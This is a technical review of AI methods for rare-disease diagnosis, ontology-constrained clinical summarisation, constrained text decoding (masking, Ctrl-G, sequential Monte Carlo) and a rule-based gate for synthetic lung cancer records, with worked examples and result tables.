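An obvious way to choose the tenth is to take the cases with the highest scores. But the score of disease d for patient x has two parts,

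s(d, x) = b(x) + r(d, x),

where b(x) is the same for every disease. A patient with many specific findings may score high against everything. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the leader's removes b(x). For Exomiser on ultra-rare diseases, selecting cases by this gap gave 29.0 percent accuracy on a tenth of the cases, while the top score by itself could not separate good suggestions from bad. For the retriever, the gap raised accuracy on the selected tenth from 45.8 to 81.0 percent.

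The drawback is limited coverage, which affects some patients more than others. The gap tends to grow with the number of findings on record. The method flagged none of the 217 patients with one or two findings, although the retriever was right for 19.4 percent of them. The method flagged 24.6 percent of patients with more than fifteen findings. Patients on a first visit, or at a clinic that does not code symptoms in detail, would rarely get a confident suggestion.

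### DeepRare

DeepRare, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, gives a language model access to the ontology and more than 40 other tools. It works in stages:

1. A language model extracts findings from the doctor's notes, and a text-matching program maps each one to the closest HPO term. It discards findings that match no term well.
2. The system searches medical literature, disease databases and the web, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. It also asks two older ranking programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, for suggestions.
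3. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, Exomiser ranks the variants.
4. The main language model proposes a list of diseases, searches for more information on each and reconsiders. If it rejects them all, the system starts again with a wider search.
5. The language model writes an explanation for each remaining disease, with links to sources.

The *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), covers 2,919 diseases. The table combines its main results with details from the preprint.

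| Cases | Patient data given to both sides | DeepRare, top 1 | Comparison, top 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all test sets except Xinhua | HPO terms | 57.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 33.4% |
| 163 from Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | HPO terms | 64.4% | Five specialists, 54.6% |
| 168 from Xinhua Hospital | HPO terms and gene sequences | 69.1% | Exomiser, 55.9% |
| 162 from a hospital in Hunan | HPO terms and gene sequences | 63.6% | Exomiser, 58.0% |

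DeepRare returns only five diagnoses, so it has no top-10 figure. Its average for the top three is 65.3 percent.

In each comparison, both sides received the same patient data but had different resources. Claude had no search tools or case bank. The specialists could use search engines but had to work from coded terms, which is not how they normally assess patients. Exomiser is a component of DeepRare, so the last two rows show what the rest of the system adds, which is about 22 more correct diagnoses out of 168 in Shanghai and about 9 out of 162 in Hunan. The comparisons on HPO terms alone leave Exomiser out, so they don't show whether DeepRare beats it without genetic data.

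The workflow clearly helps the language model. GPT-4o averaged 26.1 percent alone and 54.7 percent inside DeepRare on five public sets. Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from the bank, but some of this gain could still come from finding the answers, because many test patients come from published papers that a search might turn up. Hospital records carry less of this risk, and DeepRare's top-1 accuracy was 58 percent on 975 of them from Xinhua, so leakage from publications can't be the whole explanation. In that test, however, DeepRare had access to 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. Its accuracy on records from a hospital in Boston was 29 percent.

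PhenoBrain's developers had already claimed that it outperformed physicians at this task when Zhao and colleagues described DeepRare as the first program to do so. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (2025) reports that PhenoBrain beat 50 specialists on 75 cases, placing the right disease in its top three 61.3 percent of the time.

### What the experts agreed on

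Ten specialists reviewed 180 of DeepRare's cases, with three reviewers for each. They saw the patient's information, the diagnoses and the list of references, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. The average share of references that passed was 95.4 percent. The *Nature* abstract describes this as 95.4 percent agreement by experts with DeepRare's "reasoning chains, confirming their validity and traceability", which is a broader claim than the specialists checked.

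Few of these references were invented or irrelevant, which is useful because language models are known for inventing citations. But a reference can be relevant to a wrong diagnosis. If DeepRare's first choice was wrong in 43 percent of the 180 cases, as it was on average in the main test, about 89 percent of the references in those cases would have passed even if every bad reference belonged to one of them. A doctor who checked the links in those cases would mostly find sound articles about the wrong disease.

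The check also can't establish that a source influenced the ranking. DeepRare writes its explanation from everything it has retrieved, after it has chosen a list of diseases. The sources were available when the model ranked the diseases and may well have influenced it, but the model could instead have relied on what it learned in training, or on PhenoBrain's suggestion, and cited an article that happened to agree. The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful to how the model produced the ranking.

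A simple but expensive test would be to remove the cited article, run the case again and see whether the disease's ranking changes. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on whole components and found that adding the case search, the web search or the reconsideration step to GPT-4o improved its accuracy. This is good evidence that retrieval helps on average, but it doesn't show that a particular article changed a particular diagnosis.

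In their analysis of failures, three specialists classified 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41 percent, DeepRare had reasoned in sensible steps but weighed the findings wrongly, for example by giving too much weight to a common antibody and too little to a very low enzyme level that pointed to the answer. In another 38.5 percent, it chose a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. Factual errors and misuse of retrieved evidence accounted for only 2.5 percent each. The most common fault was therefore in how DeepRare weighed findings, which a list of sources does not show. Phenomizer's weights may be cruder, but a doctor can read them and object. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) likewise separates DeepRare's task from tracing the evidence for each finding that distinguishes two diseases.

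### Keeping the ontology's evidence

Jiang and colleagues suggest a simpler combination. Phenomizer and a language model each rank diseases without seeing the other's list, and a small network decides how much weight to give each list for this patient. In the main experiment, a disease gets

w/(its rank in Phenomizer's list) + (1 − w)/(its rank in the language model's list),

and nothing from a list that omits it. With equal weights, a disease that is second for Phenomizer and first for the language model scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. It overtakes Phenomizer's first choice if the language model did not list that disease, since the score would then be only 0.5.

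With the overlapping links removed, Phenomizer was right 12.2 percent of the time, the eight language models averaged 10.7 percent and the combination reached 20.0 percent. The method also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used to train the network. That model was right 16.6 percent of the time alone and 21.8 percent when combined with Phenomizer. On a second set of 624 patients with metabolic diseases, whose records held less information, a fixed formula with no training did as well as the network. On the main set the same formula reached 10.9 percent, less than Phenomizer alone, so the gain there depended on learning how much weight to give each list.

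A doctor could inspect Phenomizer's matched terms and p-value for 90.8 percent of the correct answers, though this is a lenient measure because it counts any disease in Phenomizer's top 100. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the terms explain Phenomizer's score but not the weight w. The absence of this evidence can still help a doctor judge an answer. When the combination promoted a disease from outside the top 100, it was right only 10.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for diseases that Phenomizer had ranked second to tenth.

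Better citations can also make the ranking worse. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* measures ranking on 10,895 test cases by the mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the correct diagnosis is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. A plain text classifier scored 0.420, and the pipeline with explanations scored 0.391. A variant that drew on supporting cases gave citations almost everywhere and scored nearly 5 for factual grounding, but its mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.355.

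### Fixed weights and hard rules

In *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, Das (2026) returns to hand-written weights. His September 2026 system, CKG Reasoner, uses no patient outcomes to set its scores. Das claims novelty for keeping several kinds of medical judgment separate within one fixed procedure, but not for combining probabilities with rules, which earlier systems had done. An early program called CLAUDE used a neural network to reconcile the outputs of a rule-based expert and a probabilistic one. Later researchers learned weighted rules from past cases, combined ontologies with fuzzy logic, and built large Bayesian networks from the HPO and the rare-disease database Orphanet. One headache program matches patients to official diagnostic criteria and deducts points for findings that count against a diagnosis.

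For each disease, a finding has four numbers: how specific it is (g), how important (I), how strongly its presence supports the disease (S) and how strongly a mismatch contradicts it (C). If m measures from 0 to 1 how well the patient fits the textbook finding, the evidence for and against is

f(m) × g × I × S and f(1 − m) × C,

where f is a curve that rises from almost 0 to almost 1. (If g is negative, the finding gives no positive support.) A perfectly matched "hallmark" finding of "major" importance and "strong" support adds 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A complete mismatch with "mild" contradiction subtracts 0.20. The program adds these up and divides by what a textbook case would score on the same findings, so missing tests do not count against a disease. Separate rules let a decisive finding confirm or exclude the disease outright.

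A doctor can audit every step, but someone has to choose the numbers. Das based the medical content mainly on guidelines from the World Health Organization and other health agencies, but the numerical scales are his own engineering choices. He warns that the final score is not a calibrated probability.

He tested the system on common infections, not rare diseases. Its accuracy was 99.6, 91.4, 89.3 and 55.8 percent on four sets of dengue patients. It was 70.7 percent for malaria and 90.6 percent for influenza, though the influenza data included the laboratory test that confirms the disease. The spread among the dengue sets suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which findings a hospital records.

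These accuracies come from the evidence scores only indirectly, through a clustering program. The program takes four summary numbers for each patient, including the total evidence and how complete it is, and divides all the patients in a dataset into two groups. The boundary between the groups depends on the other patients, so a doctor could check and agree with every line of one patient's evidence and still not be able to tell which group that patient would be in.

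## Clinical summaries written under ontology constraints

Diagnosis programs use an ontology to compare a patient's findings with disease profiles. Developers can also use one to steer a language model, as it writes, toward text that fits the patient's notes. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) tested this on hospital records. Small language models hallucinated somewhat less with the method, though only automatic scores support this. Stricter methods can guarantee that the text follows a rule, but the simplest of them distort the model's output.

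### Beam search

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Greedy search picks the most probable word each time, which can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose a note can begin with "The" (60 percent) or "Blood" (40 percent). If the best continuation has a probability of 30 percent after "The" and 90 percent after "Blood", the complete sentences have probabilities of 18 and 36 percent. Greedy search starts with "The", so it produces the sentence with a probability of 18 percent.

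Beam search keeps several drafts, called beams. At each step it extends all of them, ranks the results by total probability and drops the lowest. Mehenni and Zouaq keep ten beams and use diverse beam search, a variant that discourages near-identical beams. Having several drafts also lets a program rank them by something other than probability, such as how well they fit an ontology.

### From notes to a summary

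A tagging program called MedCAT first finds the medical terms in each note and links them to SNOMED CT. For each concept, the language model gets a prompt to write one short sentence on the note's information about that concept, or "N/A" if there is none. The prompt also includes facts from the ontology, for instance that fever involves a body temperature above the reference range. The result is a table with a sentence for each concept.

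While the model writes such a sentence, the program pauses every ten tokens, tags the new text and gives each beam three scores:

- The hierarchy score is 3 times the share of concepts in the new text that belong under the requested concept. Vancomycin, an antibiotic, counts if the prompt asked about drugs.
- The property score, with a weight of 10, rewards concepts that the ontology links to the requested one in other ways, such as body temperature for fever.
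- The similarity score is 10 times the overlap with the note in pairs of adjacent words.

Suppose the prompt asks about drugs, and the note records that the patient started vancomycin on Tuesday after a fever. One beam reads "Vancomycin started Tuesday". Its only concept is a drug, so it gets 3 points, plus perhaps 2 for similarity. Another reads "Fever on Tuesday, given an antibiotic". Only one of its two concepts is a drug, so it gets 1.5 points, plus perhaps 1 for similarity. The program converts the totals of 5 and 2.5 into probabilities by dividing e^5 and e^2.5 by their sum, which gives 92 and 8 percent.

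Mehenni's (2025) master's thesis has the same title as the paper, *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*. In it, Mehenni averages these numbers with the model's probabilities for the beams. If the model gave the second beam 60 percent and the first 40 percent, equal weights would put the first ahead by 66 to 34. Mehenni also explains that the method needs the similarity score because an ontology defines blood pressure but doesn't contain this patient's reading, so only the overlap with the note favours the right number.

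These scores rank beams without excluding any, so the method does not guarantee an accurate summary. A beam that mentions a drug the patient never had loses points but can still be selected if the others score worse.

The last stage tailors the summary to a medical field, such as radiology. The researchers identify the concepts that are unusually frequent in that field's notes and keep the top 30, along with anything up to two levels below them in the ontology. The program deletes the other rows of the table, and the language model turns the remaining rows into prose.

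If a summary leaves out a new antibiotic, the table would show the doctor whether the model missed the drug in the notes or the program later deleted it.

### Fewer inventions, by automatic measures

Mehenni and Zouaq tested the method on 400 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They used two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 (2024) and Zephyr-7B (2023), which are far weaker than current ones. A third model scored each extracted sentence from 0 to 1 on groundedness (whether the note supported it) and relevance (whether it fitted the requested concept).

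| Model | Method | Groundedness | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | Greedy search | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Phi-3 | Diverse beam search | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3 | Ontology scores | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Zephyr | Greedy search | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Zephyr | Diverse beam search | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Zephyr | Ontology scores | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The ontology scores therefore add 3 to 6 points to ordinary beam search. Some of the gain in groundedness probably comes from the similarity score, which rewards copying from the note and does not use the ontology.

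The researchers also had each system write the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. They measured the share of medical concepts in the summary that were not in the notes, and its overlap with the doctors' summary in single words (ROUGE-1) and word pairs (ROUGE-2).

| Model | Method | Concepts not in the notes | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | One prompt | 45.7% | 26.6 | 4.8 |
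| Phi-3 | Extraction only | 38.5% | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3 | Extraction and pruning | 38.0% | 28.4 | 5.5 |
| Zephyr | One prompt | 45.4% | 20.3 | 4.0 |
| Zephyr | Extraction only | 45.0% | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| Zephyr | Extraction and pruning | 43.8% | 23.4 | 4.2 |

Phi-3's summaries contained clearly less invented content, while Zephyr's hardly changed. Extraction alone slightly reduced the overlap with the doctors' text, but pruning more than made up for the loss. An older system trained specifically for this task scored 11.5 on ROUGE-2, about twice the best result here.

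This second test doesn't isolate the effect of the ontology scores, because the full method also replaces one long prompt with many short ones. More than a third of the concepts are still missing from the notes, which is surprising given that the extracted sentences scored 0.90 for groundedness. Tagging errors probably account for some of the gap. The model also writes the final prose without the ontology scores, so it can invent details at that stage.

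The measure is crude. If a note rules out pneumonia but the summary diagnoses it, the concept appears in both, so the measure doesn't count the error. Mehenni and Zouaq acknowledge that no doctor assessed the summaries and that the judging model had no medical training. They also found the method sensitive to its settings and computationally demanding. An admission with eight notes and 30 concepts in each needs 240 short answers, each generated with ten beams.

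Mehenni's thesis tests newer models, including Llama 3 8B, and again reports fewer hallucinations, as judged by another language model, Prometheus 2. Mehenni and Zouaq suggest that Zephyr improved less than Phi-3 partly because it has about twice as many parameters. If they are right, a current large model would benefit even less.

### Checking the draft instead

Later systems for clinical text mostly let the model write freely and then correct the draft. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses separate components to shorten the notes, write a draft, find unsupported statements and rewrite them. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses MedCAT to flag concepts that the source does not support. The model revises those passages and is trained with this feedback to prefer faithful summaries. *CuraView* (2026) compares each sentence of a discharge summary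 with the patient's record and looks for seven kinds of error, such as giving a diagnosis as tuberculosis instead of pneumonia.

A checker that reads whole sentences can catch contradictions that are hard to see in ten tokens. Some rules, such as those for cancer staging, need even more text because they depend on several fields of a record at once. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) argues that constraints on single tokens can't enforce staging rules.

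*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* is the work closest to Mehenni and Zouaq's extraction step. It also breaks a summary into separate questions, taken from a fixed list for heart failure, and links key details in the answers back to the notes. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. A pilot is limited evidence, but it measures whether the summary helps a doctor, which word overlap can't.

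### How a mask distorts the text

Many systems outside medicine enforce a rule at every word. They usually use a mask, which blocks any next word that would make the rule impossible to satisfy and rescales the probabilities of the others. This works well for computer code, where one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. But an allowed word can still lead to text that the model would rarely have produced without the mask.

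Suppose a hospital allows a note to name only drugs in the patient's chart. The model is about to begin a sentence with either "She started" (90 percent probability) or "Her medication did not change" (10 percent). After the first opening, it would name a drug from the chart only 1 percent of the time, while the second always leads to a sentence that satisfies the rule.

The probability that the model chooses A and obeys the rule is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For B it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Among texts that obey the rule, A's share is therefore

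0.009/(0.009 + 0.1) = 0.009/0.109,

or about 8 percent. The mask leaves A at 90 percent, because both openings can still lead to an acceptable sentence. It then blocks every drug outside the chart, so the model has to name one that is in it. Nine notes in ten now record that the patient started a drug that the model would hardly ever have named at that point. She may have been taking it for years. The mask has replaced a visible error with one that passes the hospital's check.

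The formula in *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that the distortion arises because a mask divides the probability of each complete text by the share of probability it leaves unblocked at every step. For A, that share is 0.01 when the model names the drug, so A's probability rises from 0.009 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. The mask therefore boosts a text most where the model gave most of its probability to blocked options.

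Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a non-medical example in *The Parser Already Knows*. A model writes five binary digits at random, under the rule that a string starting with 0 must contain only zeros. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With a mask, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

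Mehenni and Zouaq's method doesn't use a mask, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly. But the method also scores only the text already written, so it can keep a beam that has no good continuation.

### Looking ahead

The repair is to multiply the probability of each next word w by h(w), the chance that the finished text will obey the rule if w comes next:

P(w | rule) = P(w) × h(w) / [sum of P(v) × h(v) over all next words v].

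In the drug example, h is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which gives the correct 8 percent. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the formula is exact at every step. Masking is equivalent to setting h to 1 wherever h is above zero.

Calculating h exactly is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible sequences for the next 20 tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation "generally impractical" and instead trains the model with the mask in place, rewarding it for good complete outputs. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and estimate h.

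### Ctrl-G

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, which estimates h with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that imitates the language model. The hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next word and the next state. Everything that comes later depends only on the current state, so a program can calculate h by working backwards from the end of the text.

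A simple example is a hidden Markov model with a single state, in which every word has a 10 percent chance of being "dialysis", and a rule that "dialysis" must appear. With one word left to write, the chance of satisfying the rule is 0.1. With two left, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because the model can write "dialysis" now, or write another word now and "dialysis" last. With three left, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. Each step uses only the previous result, so the program never has to list the possible texts.

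The user gives Ctrl-G the rule as a finite automaton, a checker that reads one word at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For the rule that "gets cold" must appear, three states are enough: phrase not started, "gets" just read, and phrase found. Ctrl-G calculates the chance of satisfying the rule for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of words left. At each step it multiplies the language model's probabilities by these chances.

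The finished text satisfies the rule even if the imitation is poor, because any word that would make this impossible gets a probability of zero. A poor imitation only makes the choice among acceptable texts less accurate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". A masking program stuck the phrase onto unrelated text, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

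In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the hidden Markov model on 5 million texts generated by TULU2. The systems then continued stories or filled gaps in them, sometimes under rules about length or required phrases. Human raters who did not know the rules scored the quality from 1 to 5.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
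| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a story | Quality | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Continuing a story | Rules met | 57% | 100% |
| Continuing a story | Rules met and quality above 3 | 56% | 92% |
| Filling a gap | Quality | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Filling a gap | Rules met | 36% | 100% |
| Filling a gap | Rules met and quality above 3 | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G, but most of that difference was there without any rules. When both kinds of rule applied, Ctrl-G's quality score fell from 4.13 to 3.96 and GPT-4's fell from 4.48 to 4.26. GPT-4 still broke the rules in 41 percent of cases. So the constraints lowered Ctrl-G's quality only slightly, at least for short passages of fiction. Current models probably follow such instructions much better than GPT-4 did, which would narrow Ctrl-G's lead in obeying the rules.

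The main drawback is the extra computation. The hidden Markov model has about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter as many as the language model it approximates, and each new language model needs its own. A new rule requires no retraining, but the extra time per word grows with the size of the automaton. A small automaton can enforce a few required phrases, but a rule covering every drug name in SNOMED CT would need a very large one, which the hospital would have to rebuild for each patient's chart.

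Özgü and colleagues point out that Ctrl-G can't directly handle rules with unlimited nesting, such as the grammar of the database language SQL. Their system, SHIM, learns h from examples. It collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs, records which are valid, and fits a small statistical model to predict validity from the next token and the grammar checker's current state. On 14 small grammars, a logistic regression reduced the average divergence from the correct distribution from 0.16 with a mask to 0.04. It took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for the mask. On four SQL queries the results were mixed, and the plain mask did best on one.

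Diffusion language models, such as Steerling, avoid part of the problem. At each step they predict every blank separately, and *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives a way to sample from those predictions under a rule without a second model to imitate the language model. The sampling is exact for those predictions, but predicting the blanks separately is itself an approximation.

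### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo methods don't calculate h in advance. They write many drafts at once and correct the balance among them along the way. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) introduced the approach for constraints on language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Their program repeats three steps:

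1. It extends every draft by one token, using a mask.
2. It multiplies each draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask left unblocked. It can also run slower checks here, such as executing a half-written program, and lower the weight of drafts that fail.
3. It draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones disappear.

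With 1,000 drafts in the drug example, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. When the drafts that started with A reach the drug name, the mask blocks 99 percent of the probability, so their weights fall to 0.01. The total weight is then 900 × 0.01 + 100 = 109. A has 9 of that, so the second step has corrected A's share from 90 percent to about 8 percent.

This depends on having enough drafts. With ten, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none starts with B, and reweighting cannot add one. Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the masked and the correct distribution.

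The main tests covered four tasks and used ten drafts. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the result is. The weights in the third column correct only for the mask. The last column adds the slower checks and the redrawing of drafts.

| Task | No constraint | Mask | Mask and weights | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating a planning goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
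| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Data-science code | 0.21 | not used | not used | 0.41 |
| SQL queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The full method is much better than a mask on two of the three tasks where both apply. Correcting the distortion contributes little to this improvement, adding about 4 points for molecules and SQL and nothing for planning goals. The larger gains come from checks that use knowledge of the task, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reaches the goal. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be milder in tasks like these than in ordinary prose, which would make it more of a concern for clinical notes.

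These checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The program also writes ten texts to deliver one, although it can write them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods don't guarantee how quickly they approach the right answer and that the results can vary a lot between runs.

### What the doctor can read

With all these methods, people can read the rule and software can check that the finished text obeys it. Looking ahead could also show how much the rule changed each word's probability. In the drug example, the program could show the doctor that A had a probability of 90 percent before the rule and 8 percent after it. A large drop would warn her that the model had been about to name a drug not in the chart.

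The 90 percent comes from the language model, and none of these methods explains it. Ctrl-G also adds a second component that she can't interpret, a hidden Markov model with 32,768 unnamed states. Zhang and colleagues call this model a white-box approximation, and a program can calculate with it exactly. With sequential Monte Carlo, the text also depends on which drafts the random resampling kept.

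A rule also checks only the content it specifies. If it requires every blood pressure in a dialysis note to match the chart, a recommendation to remove fluid more slowly will always pass, because it contains no blood pressure reading.

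## Synthetic cancer records checked against SNOMED CT and staging rules

A gate that checks finished records can enforce cancer staging rules that word-level constraints can't. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for records of imaginary lung cancer patients written by a language model. The gate admits a record to a training set if it is complete, contains recognised medical terms and has a consistent stage. It does remove faulty records, but models trained on the admitted records were little better at reading real pathology reports than a model trained on every record, and some of the differences in the experiments are probably due to chance.

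### From three values to a stage

Doctors describe the extent of a cancer with three values. T runs from T1 to T4 and depends on the size of the tumour and the tissue it has grown into. N runs from N0 to N3 and records whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes. M is M1 if the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body and M0 if it has not. Challa and colleagues cite US figures in which five-year relative survival falls from 63.7 percent for localised lung cancer to 8.9 percent once it has metastasised.

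One of the patients radiologists invented for *Application of NotebookLM, a Large Language Model with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) has a 4.9-centimetre tumour in the left lung that has grown into the great vessels. The lymph nodes at the root of the right lung are enlarged, and there is no distant metastasis. By size alone the tumour would be T2, but the Merck Manuals' *International Staging System for Lung Cancer* classifies tumours that invade the great vessels as T4. Cancer in lymph nodes on the opposite side is N3, so the patient is T4 N3 M0.

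The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) manual shows how to convert the three values into a stage. Its eighth edition gives the following stages for patients without metastasis.

| | N0 | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | IA | IIB | IIIA | IIIB |
| T2 | IB or IIA | IIB | IIIA | IIIB |
| T3 | IIB | IIIA | IIIB | IIIC |
| T4 | IIIA | IIIA | IIIB | IIIC |

Every patient with M1 is stage IV, whatever the T and N values. A record with M1 and stage IIIC is therefore inconsistent. A program can detect this from those two values alone, whereas most clinical statements are harder to check.

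The staging table can change with each new edition. Version 9 of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's *AJCC Cancer Staging System* (2024) replaced it on 1 January 2025. The new version divides N2 by whether the cancer has reached one group of nodes or several. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* reports, for example, that a T1 N2 patient, formerly stage IIIA, is now either IIB or IIIA, so a program that stores only "N2" can no longer look up that patient's stage.

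Hospitals keep most of this information in prose. According to *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning*, imaging reports rarely state the stage, and even experienced physicians find it hard to memorise all the criteria. Developers want programs that can extract the three values, but training one requires many correctly labelled reports. Synthetic reports could meet this need without the privacy restrictions on real ones.

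### Writing a patient and checking the record

Systems that generate synthetic clinical text usually select the facts first and then have a language model write them up. *SynSUM* (2024) draws each patient's symptoms and conditions from a Bayesian network and has GPT-4o write a matching note. MedSyn, also from 2024, adds facts from a medical knowledge graph to the prompt. Challa and colleagues report that MedSyn's notes improved software for assigning diagnosis codes, especially rare ones. However, MedSyn uses the graph only to influence the text and never to reject any of it.

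The lung cancer pipeline also starts with facts. It works through the 32 combinations of T, N and M in turn and picks an age between 45 and 80, a sex and a tumour type at random. The language model then writes a record with eight parts: staging, tumour type, molecular drivers, demographics, imaging findings, treatment, health equity factors and a narrative. The gate applies three checks:

- Structure (S): every required field is present and none is empty.
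- Ontology (O): an annotation service called BioPortal finds at least one SNOMED CT term.
- Staging logic (C): a record with M1 has stage IV, and a record with T, N and M values has a stage.

The gate admits record x only if all three hold, which Challa and colleagues write as

G(x) = S ∧ O ∧ C.

The fictional patient above would pass, and a small change to the record would make it fail.

| | Valid record | Invalid record |
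| --- | --- | --- |
| T, N and M | T4 N3 M0 | T4 N3 M1 |
| Stage | IIIC | IIIC |
| Narrative | Tumour in the great vessels, cancer in opposite nodes | The same, with a metastasis in the liver |
| Structure | Pass: all fields filled | Pass: all fields filled |
| Ontology | Pass: "lung" is a recognised term | Pass: "lung" is a recognised term |
| Staging logic | Pass | Fail: M1 requires stage IV |
| Result | Admitted | Rejected |

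These checks are much looser than the staging table. If the valid record had stage I instead of IIIC, it would still pass, because it has no metastasis and its stage field is not empty. Challa and colleagues later tried a fuller set of rules that would catch this error but would still accept a T4 N2 M0 patient at stage II, where the table gives IIIB. A simple lookup of all 32 combinations would have caught both errors.

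A more serious omission is that no check compares the narrative with the labels. Challa and colleagues introduce the problem of impossible records with a note that assigns T2 N0 M0 to a patient whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Their gate, as they describe it, would accept that note because the N field contains a permitted value, the stage can agree with it, and the affected nodes appear only in the text. Such a mismatch is probably the most harmful kind of error for training, since a model learns to extract stages from pairs of text and label.

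### What an ungated set contains

The three controlled studies used three language models as generators. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are general models from 2024, and ClinicalCamel-70B is a medical model from 2023. *Classifying Cancer Stage with Open-Source Clinical Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier tested ClinicalCamel-70B on reading stages from pathology reports.

In the first study, the researchers generated 512 records without a gate and ran the checks only to count failures. Of these records, 29.9 percent failed the structure check and 20.1 percent failed the staging check. The researchers then generated another 512 records with the full gate. The table shows both runs by generator.

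| Generator | Records per run | Passed structure, no gate | Passed staging, no gate | Admitted by full gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 100% | 100% | 128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 192 | 100% | 100% | 168 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 192 | 20.3% | 46.4% | 44 |

Every structural and staging failure in the ungated run came from ClinicalCamel. The 29.9 and 20.1 percent failure rates therefore depend on how many of the 512 records that model wrote, and both would have been zero if the researchers had used only the other two models. Someone who builds such a dataset with a current model would probably get results closer to those in the first two rows.

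Challa and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't help a model produce well-structured records. That may be true, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. OpenAI's interface forced GPT-4o to produce valid JSON, the format of the records, while the other two models had no such help. ClinicalCamel, which was built on Llama 2, also came without a prompt template. The researchers gave it one in the style of Llama 3, which did not exist when ClinicalCamel was trained.

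The 20.1 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because the staging check fails records with a missing stage as well as those with the wrong one. ClinicalCamel often left fields out, and all its staging failures also had structural faults, so some of these records may have been incomplete rather than contradictory. The paper does not count contradictions separately.

### Which check does the work

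In the second study, Challa and colleagues traced the 512 records of the full-gate run through the checks in order. The structure check rejected 148, all from ClinicalCamel, and left 364. The ontology check rejected 24 more, all from Llama, and the staging check rejected none, so 340 records entered the training set. The fuller staging rules also found no contradictions among the structurally valid records. Challa and colleagues call the structure check the "load-bearing" filter and describe the staging check as a safeguard for generators that write complete but contradictory records.

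The difference in how many records the checks reject depends partly on their order. In this run, 117 of ClinicalCamel's records failed the staging check, and all of them had already failed the structure check. If the staging check had come first, it would have rejected those 117, and the structure check would have rejected only another 31. A fairer comparison is how many bad records would enter if a developer removed one check and kept the other two. That number is 31 for structure, 24 for ontology and none for staging. The staging check was still redundant here, but the other two checks would have caught all but 31 of the 148 records that the structure check rejected.

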